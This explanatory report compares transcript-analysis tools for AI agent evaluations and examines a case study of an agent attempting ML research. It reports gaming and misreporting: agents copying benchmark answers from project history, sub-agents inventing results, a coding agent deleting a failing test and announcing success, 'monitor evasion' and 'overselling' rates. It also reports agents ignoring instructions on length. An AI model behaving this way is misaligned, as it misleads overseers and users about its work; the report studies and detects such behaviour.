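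An expert needs the full transcript, including the code the agent wrote, to find out whether a Transect label is true. Giving people and judges the same information is a fair test of whether a judge does its job as well as a person would, but both could be wrong. An expert who saw only the short excerpt from turn 150, for example, might also choose Repairing, and the test would count the judge as correct.

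If the expert labelled 100 randomly chosen turns and matched Transect on 85 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from about 77% to 91%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because turns from the same run tend to resemble each other. A random sample might also contain no copied answers. The evaluator could add turns where the judges used a rare label, but would also need to check some with common labels, because any cases the judges missed would be among those. The sample should also include turns on which the judges agreed, because the audit cannot flag an error that they all made.

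For some questions, a small set of human labels may be enough on its own. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%. Combining human and model labels without a statistical correction gave 30% to 40%. So an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid claiming a difference that isn't there might do better with 100 turns labelled by an expert than with thousands labelled by a model.

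Explicit behaviour is probably the best place to start. Dubois and colleagues report that judges show promise on obvious signs of cheating but may do less well on subtle ones. An evaluator might therefore find the labels for running tests accurate enough to use, but not those for copying answers. Transect doesn't record such findings, so the evaluator has to note which Spec, judge and package version they apply to. If any of these changes, the old accuracy figure may no longer hold.

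## What did Transect show about an AI agent doing research?

Transect's one published case study follows an AI agent trying to write a machine-learning paper. Pilditch and colleagues analysed a single run and found that the agent used most of its tokens writing and reviewing the manuscript, and hardly any on new ideas. The researchers who organised the evaluation also studied their agents' transcripts, and an expert graded an agent's paper on the same question. Their findings help check Transect's, although the graded paper may well have come from a different run.

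### Giving an agent someone else's research question

The run was part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that tests agents on long, realistic tasks. Its members come from government, universities and non-profits. In the first CRUX experiment, described in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The second experiment tested whether agents can do AI research.

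*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses a method called shadow evaluation. Researchers whose paper is written but not yet public state its main question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper, which the researchers grade as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

Most tests of AI research ability use a score that a program can calculate, such as the accuracy of a model the agent has trained. These tests leave out research where the hard part is choosing what to try or noticing that an approach has failed. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review, but reviewers' decisions are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many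 papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

Someone who has spent months on a question can judge an answer in more depth, and the agent can't look up findings that aren't public. But the graders know an AI wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach. The grading also takes days of an expert's time, so CRUX covered only two papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about language model personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models, separate credit for running experiments, its own virtual machine and access to the web.

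### The TabPFN task

Transect's case study uses the TabPFN question. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will have to return within a month. It gives TabPFN a table of past patients, including who came back, and a list of new patients. TabPFN predicts which new patients will return in one pass, without training on the hospital's data.

Past patients may stop being a good guide to new ones. If the hospital starts to admit more people in their seventies, the data will look different, but the predictions may be as accurate as before. If it opens a children's ward and all the past patients were adults, the predictions may become much worse. The hospital won't find out until it learns which children came back. An ordinary test for changes in the data could flag both changes.

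The agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm only for the harmful kind of change, without knowing the right answers for the new patients. It could look inside the model, and its method had to use a property specific to this type of model. The detector also had to beat a list of standard detectors and pass a test, specified in advance, that could prove it wrong. The agent then had to write a manuscript that it judged, in its own review, worthy of a major conference, and supply the code to reproduce the results. A human operator could help with practical problems over the chat app Telegram but did not direct the research.

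The agent was an Anthropic Claude model running in OpenClaw. As orchestrator, it produced 580 outputs and made 554 tool calls. It launched sub-agents 79 times, received 57 messages from the operator and went through 8 context compactions. Pilditch and colleagues report that the run used almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from work the orchestrator had delegated.

### Was this the run that the expert graded?

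Three of the four authors of the Transect paper also worked on the CRUX paper, yet the two papers give different details.

| | Run in the Transect paper | Main TabPFN run in the CRUX paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8, with extra-high reasoning |
| References in the agent's manuscript | 46 | 36 |
| References in the human paper | 69 | 69 |
| Human help | 57 operator messages | Three documented interventions |
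| Grade from an author of the human paper | None reported | 1 out of 6 |

The run in the Transect paper could be an earlier trial. Kirgis and colleagues say they tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Opus 4.8 as the best, but they don't list a trial with Opus 4.7. The two pilot runs they describe on these papers used Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off, and the only other trial they identify used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

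Alternatively, one of the papers may name the wrong model. That alone wouldn't explain why the reference counts differ, but the agent in the main run rewrote its manuscript at a late stage, so the two teams might have counted references in different drafts. The published details don't show which explanation is right. The 1 out of 6 is therefore a grade for an agent-written paper on the same question, but it may not apply to the paper from the run that Transect analysed.

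### How the research unfolded

Pilditch and colleagues described the run by labelling every orchestrator output with two sets of categories. The first set could apply to almost any AI research.

| Research activity | What the orchestrator is doing |
|---|---|
| Hypothesising | Proposing a new mechanism, approach or explanation |
| Literature grounding | Using earlier work to guide the research |
| Experiment design | Deciding what to vary and what to measure |
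| Analysis design | Choosing the statistics for interpreting the evidence |
| Falsification | Designing or running a test that could disprove its own hypothesis, having decided beforehand what would count as failure |
| Research engineering | Building, running or monitoring work it has already planned |
| Debugging | Fixing broken code |
| Evidence interpretation | Working out what a result means for the science |
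| Reflecting | Reassessing its progress or strategy |
| Writing up | Drafting, revising or reviewing the manuscript |

The second set is specific to this task and has 13 named categories, including solution ideation, benchmark construction, falsification tests, manuscript write-up and self-review. Another, non-research engineering, covers chores such as arranging permissions and managing files. Both sets also have an Other category.

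The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model the Transect paper names as the agent. It labelled each output five times under each set. Unlike Transect's built-in phase judge, it read each output in full, along with up to three outputs on either side.

The timeline begins with a long stretch in which the agent sets up its environment and works out what it may use, while the operator sends frequent messages, mostly about permissions. Much of the agent's early literature reading comes after that. In the middle of the run, the agent alternates between building a benchmark, evaluating models on it and trying to disprove its own claims. The last part is mostly writing and self-review, with sub-agents drafting text, checking citations and acting as reviewers.

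Few of the labels suggest that the agent was coming up with ideas. Only 2 of the 580 outputs are labelled Hypothesising, compared with 56 for Reflecting and 27 for Evidence interpretation. In both Hypothesising outputs, the orchestrator was planning new theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed, and it handed the work to a sub-agent.

One explanation is that the agent formed few hypotheses. But each output could have only one main label, as Pilditch and colleagues point out. If the agent proposed an idea in two sentences and then spent a page planning the code for it, the judge might reasonably have labelled the output Research engineering. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that a behaviour was absent.

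The labels also leave out delegated work, which accounted for 89% of the tokens, because they cover only the orchestrator's outputs. A sub-agent could have come up with three new detectors without adding to the count. Even for the orchestrator, the count measures outputs, not ideas, so a single output listing six possible detectors would count once.

The judge labelled no outputs as Analysis design, which is a reason to doubt the counts. The agent compared detectors and tested whether its claims held up, which is hard to do without choosing some statistics. It probably made those choices in outputs that the judge labelled as something else, such as Experiment design. The judge could have missed Hypothesising in the same way.

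The judge's five answers were the same for 474 outputs (81.7%) under the first set of categories and 476 (82.1%) under the second. Reflecting and Evidence interpretation were among the less stable labels. The judge gave mixed answers on 106 outputs under the first set, and if a tenth of those should have been labelled Hypothesising, the count for that label would rise from 2 to about 13. The exact count is therefore unreliable, but 13 would still be a small part of the run, so the finding that the orchestrator seldom devoted an output to new ideas is fairly safe.

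### Where the tokens went

Pilditch and colleagues also added up the tokens for each activity, using the `new_work` measure, which is meant to leave out repeated text. They counted a sub-agent's tokens toward the activity the orchestrator was doing when it launched the sub-agent.

| Activity | New-work tokens | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Manuscript write-up | 2.9 million | 20% |
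| Non-research engineering | About 2.2 million | 15% |
| Everything else | About 1.6 million | 11% |
| **Total** | **14.5 million** | **100%** |

The agent therefore used about a ninth of its tokens on everything between setting up and writing up, including building the detector, testing it and reading the literature. Coming up with ideas for solutions took about 22,000 tokens, or 0.15% of the total.

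These figures probably exaggerate how lopsided the work was, because a new sub-agent starts with no context and everything it reads at first counts as new work. If ten reviewers each read the same 20,000-token manuscript, the reading alone adds 200,000 tokens, nine times the total for ideation.

However, ideas don't take many tokens. The 22,000 tokens are roughly 16,000 words, which is enough to propose several detectors. The count shows that the agent did not dwell on ideation, but an agent with one excellent idea might have used fewer tokens.

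The heading "self-review" also covers work that isn't reviewing, such as finding citations. Citation sub-agents used about 5 million tokens across the run, much of that during drafting and self-review. They seem to have been looking for support for the existing manuscript more than for new directions.

Pilditch and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the overall pattern. The agent may prefer practical work and writing because they are easier to make progress on, the harness may support scientific work poorly, or the agent may have done scientific reasoning that the transcript doesn't record. The task itself is another likely cause, because the agent had to produce a manuscript that passed its own review, and each failure would lead to more writing and reviewing.

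The total of 14.5 million tokens of new work includes text the agents received as well as text they wrote, so it doesn't have to match the 13 million tokens they are supposed to have generated. But if the 13 million are all written text, the agents received only about 1.5 million tokens of new text, which seems too little for agents that were reading papers, code and one another's drafts.

The 13 million might instead be the sub-agents' share of the total, since 89% of 14.5 million is 12.9 million. But the three largest activities in the table also add up to 12.9 million, so the match could be a coincidence. Pilditch and colleagues don't explain how they got the 13 million, and the definitions alone aren't enough to reconcile the two figures.

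### What the agents shared

Because so much of the work was delegated, a reviewer might want to know whether the agents used one another's results. Pilditch and colleagues wrote a structural scanner that detects when one agent opened a file that another had written earlier. It produced 922 access records from 131 sessions. A session is a conversation or task with its own log, and there are more sessions than sub-agents because the harness also ran scheduled tasks and kept separate logs for the main agent and the Telegram chat. In 346 of the records, one sub-agent opened a file written by another.

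About two thirds of the records (614) concern the manuscript folder, which holds drafts, reviews and the files needed to produce the PDF. The draft of the experiments section alone accounts for 102. This fits the token figures, but it doesn't show that the manuscript took up two thirds of the collaboration, because agents can also pass on results through direct messages and shell commands, some of which the scanner missed.

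An agent can open a file without using it, so the researchers tried to classify why each agent had opened each file. Simple rules settled 150 cases, and a judge labelled another 214, giving the same answer all five times for 166 of them. The other 558 cases, or 61% of the total, remained unclear.

In one of the clearer cases, a sub-agent had instructions to fix five major and four minor presentation problems and then rebuild the manuscript. It opened the paper's third blind review, and the judge labelled this as responding to an assessment all five times. Someone reviewing the records would still have to read the sub-agent's edits to find out whether it fixed the nine problems.

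### Did the operator or the compactions change the agent's course?

The task-specific labels divide the run into 129 phases. Pilditch and colleagues counted how often a new phase began soon after an operator message or a context compaction, measuring the distance in orchestrator tool calls.

| | New phase within 3 steps | New phase within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| After an operator message (57) | 18 (32%) | 28 (49%) |
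| After a compaction (8) | 3 (38%) | 4 (50%) |

They warn that the operator may sometimes have been replying to a change that was already under way.

The counts are also lower than chance would suggest. With 129 phases in 580 outputs, a new phase begins every four or five outputs on average. If the changes were scattered at random, a new phase would follow about 53% of outputs within three steps and about 92% within ten. This baseline is rough and assumes that the researchers counted changes among all 129 phases. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that messages or compactions pushed the agent into new activities. The most likely reason for the low counts is that most of the messages arrived during long stretches of practical work, when the agent's activity changed less often.

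The agent's phases follow one another in two loops. In one, the agent moves between building the benchmark, evaluating models, testing which parts of its method matter and trying to disprove its claims. In the other, it alternates between writing and self-review. There is no equally strong loop of proposing, comparing and discarding ideas. Pilditch and colleagues suggest testing whether this would change if the agent had to compare several methods before it starts writing, or had to complete an ideation stage.

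### Checking the references

The researchers could compare the agent's bibliography with that of a human paper on the same question. They looked up every reference in three online catalogues of research papers.

| | Agent's manuscript | Human paper |
|---|---|---|
| Found in at least one catalogue | 20 | 60 |
| Title matched, but without a linked identifier | 8 | 5 |
| Unconfirmed | 18 | 4 |
| **Total** | **46** | **69** |

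So 39% of the agent's references were unconfirmed, compared with 6% of those in the human-written paper. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented, because catalogues have gaps and a small mistake in a title can prevent a match. But the human-written paper provides a rough baseline for real bibliographies in this field, and the agent's rate is far above it. The citation sub-agents used about 109,000 tokens for each reference in the manuscript, and someone would still have to check 18 references by hand.

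The two papers share only 13 references, and the works in the human bibliography cite one another more than those in the agent's do. The agent may have missed part of the background that specialists know. Pilditch and colleagues suggest giving an agent the human bibliography at the start to see whether its ideas improve.

This comparison with a human paper is the most useful part of the case study for judging quality, and it used no behaviour labels. Most evaluations have no human paper to compare with.

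### What the expert thought of the graded paper

The agent in CRUX's main TabPFN run failed to find a detector that used the model's inner workings. It turned this into a negative result, claiming that signals from inside the model could not do better than ordinary methods, and proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote the human paper, gave the manuscript 1 out of 6, a strong reject, and was certain of the verdict. The agent had tried a few signals and concluded that none could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". He thought the alternative detector largely repeated published methods. The detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper was full of irrelevant engineering details. It was also over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected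 it without a review.

Nguyen did praise the manuscript's honesty about its limitations. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents could do the engineering. The agents managed rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The paper on personas did slightly better, with 2 out of 6.

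### Where the two accounts agree

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that the CRUX team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. The team identified five recurring failures, only some of which resemble Transect's findings.

| Failure identified by CRUX | Example from the main TabPFN run | Transect's analysis of its run |
|---|---|---|
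| Poor judgement about what makes a publishable paper | Drew a sweeping conclusion from a few tests, mostly on artificial changes | No direct evidence, because the labels describe activities and not their quality |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject" | A loop of writing and self-review that used about three quarters of the tokens |
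| Failure to abandon an approach and start again | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never changed course | Both Hypothesising outputs develop an existing detector |
| Poor use of time and money | Finished with 59% of its model budget unspent | Not covered, because the timeline shows neither hours nor budgets |
| Drifting from instructions | Ignored limits on the paper's length | Not examined |

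The closest match is the loop of writing and reviewing. Transect shows how large the loop was and where it occurred in the run, but good researchers also return to a draft many times, so this alone doesn't show a failure. The CRUX team could call it one because they had read the reviews and seen the agent add caveats and narrow its claims instead of addressing the main criticisms.

The two accounts aren't independent. Pilditch worked on the CRUX log analysis, and Pilditch and colleagues cite the CRUX finding that agents wrote thorough negative results instead of papers with new ideas. They don't say whether they chose the case study's categories before learning of that finding. Anyone who already suspects that an agent lacks ideas is likely to notice if there are few Hypothesising labels. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone unaware of the CRUX findings had chosen the categories.

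CRUX also looked for things that the Transect case study did not. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results, and the orchestrator caught all five. In one run, an agent also saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository. The label Research engineering could be correct even for a sub-agent that makes up results while running an experiment, so an evaluator would need a scanner designed to find such cases.

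### Where the accounts differ

Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all the engineering without human help, and document three interventions: the team repaired a fault in OpenClaw, gave the agents another 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. In the Transect run, the operator sent 57 messages, often to provide permissions or credentials that the agent needed to continue.

Part of the gap may come from different counting methods, since one intervention can take several messages. Kirgis and colleagues also say that people provided credentials and set up the repository, which they class as logistics. The claim about engineering may be fair, but it doesn't mean the agents worked alone. If Transect analysed an early trial, the team may have removed some of the obstacles before the main runs. Anyone estimating how much staff time such an agent needs would need to look at the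 messages as well as the list of interventions.

The disagreement over early exploration matters more, because it affects what a developer should try to fix. Transect's labels make it look as if the agent had hardly any ideas. In the CRUX account, the agents started with several good ideas, which the human authors found similar to their own first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests and couldn't come up with anything better.

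A required ideation stage, like the one Pilditch and colleagues suggest, might help an agent that has too few ideas, but an agent that drops good ideas too early needs better ways to test them. CRUX had already tried something close to an ideation stage. After seeing agents commit too quickly in the pilot runs, the team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a sub-agent judged that they had explored enough. The main TabPFN agent still committed to its headline finding about 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

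That is some evidence for the CRUX account, but it isn't conclusive, because the team increased the agents' reasoning effort at the same time and the agents had a way around the 48-hour rule. Each account could also be true of different runs. For the main TabPFN run, the CRUX account is more convincing because it is based on the content of the ideas and an expert's opinion of them. Someone could check whether it also fits the Transect run by reading the outputs in which the agent first proposed its detector and looking at what the sub-agents proposed.

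Another difference is that Nguyen was impressed by the literature review in the main run, whereas 18 references in the Transect run were unconfirmed. Kirgis and colleagues say that the pilot runs had poor literature reviews, which would fit with the Transect run being an early trial. But a reviewer can also be impressed by a literature review without checking every reference.

The CRUX conclusions also have weaknesses. Only two papers were graded, and the graders were comparing the agents' work with their own. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to their first conclusions. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the main TabPFN run, and the agent lost some of its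 context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this affected the outcome, because the personas run had only five restarts and went wrong in similar ways.

### Trying a second model

To see whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The agent had the same limits on time and money. If it stopped early, the harness used another copy of the model to review the paper, then sent the agent back to work.

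This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out different hypotheses, so it had little left for experiments or writing when it began to test one on a larger scale. It found and used a dataset with real changes, which the first agent had mostly done without, but its experiments were still too small, and the team found no new contribution in the paper. They don't report a grade from Nguyen.

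The second run makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but both the model and the harness had changed, so the run can't separate their effects. It also casts some doubt on the idea that more exploration would have solved the problem, because this agent spent longer on its hypotheses and still ended with a negative result.

In August 2026, the team planned to repeat the evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5's results may not show what the strongest models can do on this evaluation, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Developers have since released stronger models, so the grade of 1 out of 6 and the run that Transect analysed are not good evidence of how well an agent would do today.

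## How does Transect compare with other transcript tools?

Transect is for studying one run closely, or several attempts at the same task. Most other transcript tools are for finding patterns across many runs. An evaluator with 400 payroll runs might use one of those tools to find the few worth reading, then open them in Transect.

As of early December 2026, no head-to-head test of Transect against another tool was readily available. Pilditch and colleagues compare the tools only by their features. Anyone choosing between them has to rely mostly on the makers' own documentation, which describes what each tool does but is poor evidence of how much time it saves or how many problems it misses.

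### What Transect adds to Inspect Scout

With Scout alone, an evaluator would have to line up the results of separate scanners, design a way to display them and keep the definitions the same from one software-repair task to the next. Transect's timeline, report and Spec do these three jobs, which should save more work when the evaluator has more questions about a run.

Scout alone is simpler for answering a single question. The evaluator needs one scanner and one table, rather than 400 reports, to find out how many of the 400 payroll agents opened the answer file. They could also start in Transect, then write a scanner for something they noticed in one run and use Scout to apply it to the rest.

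### How Docent analyses many runs

Transluce used Docent for its Terminal-Bench comparison. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, the tool is meant to identify which failures or faults in the test environment explain an evaluation's results. UK AISI lists Docent and Scout among the analysis tools for Inspect, so an evaluator with Inspect logs can use either.

Docent's original method was to search and then cluster. The evaluator might select the failed runs and write a rubric, such as "types of environment issues". A language model then checked each run against the rubric, and Docent grouped the results. Transluce's *Search and clustering* now recommends the analysis plan, a newer method in which a coding agent writes the steps.

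Coding agents can analyse transcripts quickly, but they may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that fit a misleading story. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) points out that the final answer doesn't reveal these problems, and that checking hundreds of lines of the coding agent's own logs is tedious. An analysis plan breaks the work into steps that a person can inspect.

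Suppose the evaluator wants to know how many of the 400 payroll agents copied their answers, and how they found them. The coding agent might propose this plan:

| Step | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | Selects the runs that got full marks |
| 2 | Reading | Asks a language model whether the agent in each run copied its answers |
| 3 | Query | Collects the cases where the model said yes |
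| 4 | Reading | Asks a language model to group those cases by how the agent found the answers |

A query step filters or combines data without a language model. A reading step sends each row of the query's results to a model, so if 250 runs got full marks, step 2 makes 250 calls. Step 3 puts all the positive cases into one row, so step 4 makes only one call.

Before a reading step runs, the evaluator can see its full prompt, the data it will receive and the format of the answer. They might notice, for example, that the plan leaves out failed runs and so would miss agents that tried to cheat but got the answers wrong. Afterwards, each result can include links to the passages the model relied on.

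Transluce demonstrated this on SWE-rebench, which tests whether agents can resolve recent issues in real software. The plan was for GPT-5.5 to score each of 200 successful runs from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. The team found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. The method was fast, but a demonstration like this can't show how many cases it missed.

The human check is also optional. An evaluator can tell the coding agent to approve the plan automatically, and some of the example prompts in Transluce's *Docent Agent* include this instruction. Each step can link only to what it received. If step 4 in the payroll plan received only the answers from step 2, its groups would link to those answers, and the evaluator would have to go back another step to reach the transcripts.

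Transluce also warns against asking a model to confirm a difference between two runs, because the model is likely to find one even if none exists. An evaluator who suspects that one payroll agent tests its work less than another should have the model measure testing in each run separately, then compare the figures without the model. The same advice would apply to anyone using a coding assistant to compare two Transect reports.

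### Severe misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

Most of the studies discussed so far looked at agents in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used Docent to study 8,600 sessions in which people were using coding agents for real work. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's staff and systems.

The study looked for "overselling", which means giving a false or overconfident account of the work, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of software tests couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted the test and announced that the conversion was complete.

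The team read individual sessions to choose the behaviours, then used Anthropic's Claude Fable to help draft a detailed rubric for each. A language model applied the rubrics and classed a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to users.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
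|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang's summary gives a rate of around 2% for each behaviour across the 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate for SWE-chat alone, and the rate for both sources combined is about 1%. Neither figure is a good estimate for coding agents in general, because the rate evidently depends a lot on whose sessions they are. The judges may also have missed some severe cases, because the team tried especially hard to avoid false alarms among them.

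The study can't show which models behave worst either. Each model worked on a different set of sessions, and Zhang says comparisons between them are unreliable.

Measuring rates this low takes thousands of sessions. Transect would be a poor tool for that, but it could be useful for examining individual sessions afterward. For the agent that deleted a test, a timeline could show how long the agent had tried to fix the test first, and whether a compaction had removed the instruction to convert every test.

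### Is Transect more reusable than Docent?

Pilditch and colleagues say that Docent's language-model assistants help people navigate transcripts interactively, whereas Transect provides a reusable pipeline that evaluators can apply to many samples and attempts.

Docent's present features don't support this contrast. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a plan is an ordinary Python script that people can read, edit and run again. Unchanged steps reuse their saved results, and evaluators can save a reading step that works well and use it again later. An evaluator could therefore write one plan for all software-repair tasks and apply it to each new set of runs. Pilditch and colleagues themselves cite Transluce's page on analysis plans.

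The more important difference is that Transect provides a ready-made timeline of a run, with activity labels, token use and compactions on the same axis. Docent's plans produce tables of answers, and its coding agent can write a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Someone could build much of this timeline in Docent by cutting a transcript into slices and having a model label each slice from a fixed list, but they would have to design the analysis and the display themselves.

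An evaluator using Docent would also have to arrange any voting, because a reading step makes only one call for each row of input. Docent reuses saved results when nothing has changed, so repeating a step would probably return the same answers. The evaluator would need a way around this to test whether a judge is consistent. Transect's k-roll regime runs this test automatically and reports the agreement between answers.

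According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, a Docent judge receives the full content of the messages by default, whereas Transect's phase judge gets excerpts of up to 300 characters. A Docent judge would therefore have a better chance of noticing the payroll agent's copied answers, provided the run was short enough for the model to take in. For a run of several million tokens, the evaluator would have to use slices or summaries, which can leave out the important detail.

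The tools also differ in where the transcripts go. Evaluators load them into Docent's platform, but they can run Transect as a package on their own computers. Transect still sends parts of the transcript to another company if that company hosts the judge model. Loading transcripts into Docent or sending parts of them to another company could be a problem for a sensitive cyber test.

### Finding behaviour that nobody thought to look for

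A label or rubric usually describes behaviour the evaluator already has in mind. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding behaviour that evaluators haven't specified in advance. It is based on the idea that cheating often shows up as behaviour that is much more common in one group of agents than in the others. The groups might be different models on the same task, or one model on different tasks.

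Hodoscope treats each tool call as a separate action. A language model summarises the action and its likely purpose in two short lines, leaving out names specific to the project, so that searching for a function is described the same way in any project. A second model turns each summary into a long list of numbers, and similar summaries get similar numbers. Hodoscope uses these numbers to place the actions on a two-dimensional map.

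For every point on the map, it calculates how densely one group's actions are packed there and subtracts the average density of the other groups. If the density is 0.30 for model D and 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03 for models A, B and C, the difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. Areas where the difference is positive are red on the map. A reviewer clicks on a few actions in a red area and decides whether anything is wrong.

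This led Zhong and colleagues to a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes much of the code from a real program and asks an agent to rewrite it. The original code was still in the project's history, and the agent had been copying it back. A red area for MiniMax-M2.5 contained many commands for looking through that history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

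Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have gone from eight successes to three, and the others would have lost two each. A drop of two could easily be luck for any one model, but all four are less likely to have dropped by chance.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to look at before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. They used Commit0 and two benchmarks where the cheating was already known.

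| | Hodoscope's suggested order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore needed 6 to 23 times fewer actions. But a fixed rule decided which actions counted as cheating, so the figures hold only if a reviewer would recognise cheating on sight. They also cover only finding the first case, not every kind of cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared Hodoscope with random sampling and a standard clustering method, but not with Docent, Scout or Transect.

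They use an example from SWE-bench to argue for leaving the decision to a person. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the project's history to find the answer, the model called this a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

Docent lets an evaluator ask an open question such as "What mistakes did the agent make?" and group the answers, so Zhong and colleagues go too far in saying that it, like Scout, requires the investigator to have a behaviour in mind. But if the model answering the question mistakes a cheating command for a routine one, it will probably leave the command out, and the cheating won't appear in any group. Hodoscope can still show a cluster of such commands, because its summarising model doesn't have to judge whether they are wrong.

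Hodoscope can miss things too. If every payroll agent copied the answers, no group would stand out. If only one agent in 400 did, its few actions might not form a visible cluster. Many of the differences on the map will also be harmless, such as one model fixing bugs in a particular way more often than the others.

An evaluator who finds something can turn it into a category for a Transect Spec or a rubric for Docent. They should test the result, because examples don't always help a judge. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a judge's prompt and measured the share of cheating it caught at a 5% false alarm rate. GPT-4.1 improved from 36.3% to 43.7%, but GPT-5.4-mini, with high reasoning effort, fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. The researchers suggest that the stronger model may have focused too narrowly on the examples.

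### Automated Information Triage

ICML's abstract of a 2026 keynote, *From Scores to Process Evidence*, describes a method that sounds much like Transect. The method, Automated Information Triage, uses scanners, language-model judges and links to the source to turn long agent runs into evidence for expert reviewers. The speaker illustrated it with a case study of AI research and development, as Pilditch and colleagues do for Transect.

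Automated Information Triage starts with the claim the evaluation is meant to support. For the payroll task, that might be "this model can repair tax software without help". Experts then set the success criteria, the milestones and the files to examine. A Transect Spec can include such expert advice, but it mainly describes the agent's activities. Automated Information Triage also analyses the files an agent produces, which Transect's built-in scanners don't do. That could matter in the payroll example, where the final code contains the copied answers even if the agent never mentions them in its messages.

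The abstract doesn't name the speaker or mention Transect, and as of early December 2026 no readily available source confirmed who gave the talk. The talk could describe an earlier version of Transect or a separate project with similar aims. The abstract reports no results, and the speaker lists the validity of the method's signals among the open questions.

### Choosing a tool

Companies that run agents for customers often use tracing products such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize Phoenix and Weights & Biases Weave. Pilditch and colleagues describe these as tools for inspecting records, debugging and monitoring applications, and say that LangSmith and Langfuse also support experiments and evaluation of live systems. These products suit a developer who wants to know why a customer's request failed. For long evaluations, Pilditch and colleagues see the combined timeline as Transect's contribution,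 but they haven't tested whether reviewers do better with it than with a tracing product.

Since the tools do different jobs, the best place to start depends on the question:

| Question | Where to start |
|---|---|
| What happened during this long run? | Transect |
| How many runs contain a behaviour I can describe? | Scout or Docent |
| Why does one model score lower than another? | Docent, followed by an experiment |
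| Is one group of agents doing something unexpected? | Hodoscope |
| Why is a live application failing? | A tracing product |

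## What can one analysed run show, and what needs more evidence?

An evaluator can learn a lot about a run from its Transect report. In the case study, the agent was sorting out permissions for a long time at the start and used most of its tokens on the manuscript, and anyone with the transcript can check both points. A general claim such as "This model neglects new ideas" could be wrong even if every label in the report is right, because the model might behave differently on another attempt or task, or in another setup.

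Pilditch and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. They say that claims about the agent's research ability or the causes of its behaviour would require several attempts at several tasks, independent labels from experts and a statistical model of how runs differ.

### Why 580 turns are not 580 observations

Suppose a payroll run has 580 turns and the judge labels 116 of them, or 20%, as Testing. If the labels are right, 20% is the exact figure for that run, with no sampling error, because the judge labelled every turn.

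A confidence interval calculated from the turns of one run doesn't show how much the model's behaviour varies between runs. If an evaluator treats the turns as a random sample of that behaviour, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 23% for Testing's share of the turns. But if they repeated the task four times, Testing might make up 35%, 10%, 28% and 12% of the turns, all outside that interval.

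The formula fails because it assumes the turns are independent. An agent that decides early to test every change may keep testing for hundreds of turns because of that one decision. The five runs are better evidence of what the model tends to do. Their average is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 34% based on the five percentages.

Having the judge label the same run again doesn't help show how the agent usually behaves. Five passes over 580 turns produce 2,900 labels, but they all describe one run. Transect's reliability audit gives 95% intervals for some figures, but these intervals ignore the links between turns, so they can be too narrow for a claim about the agent's usual behaviour.

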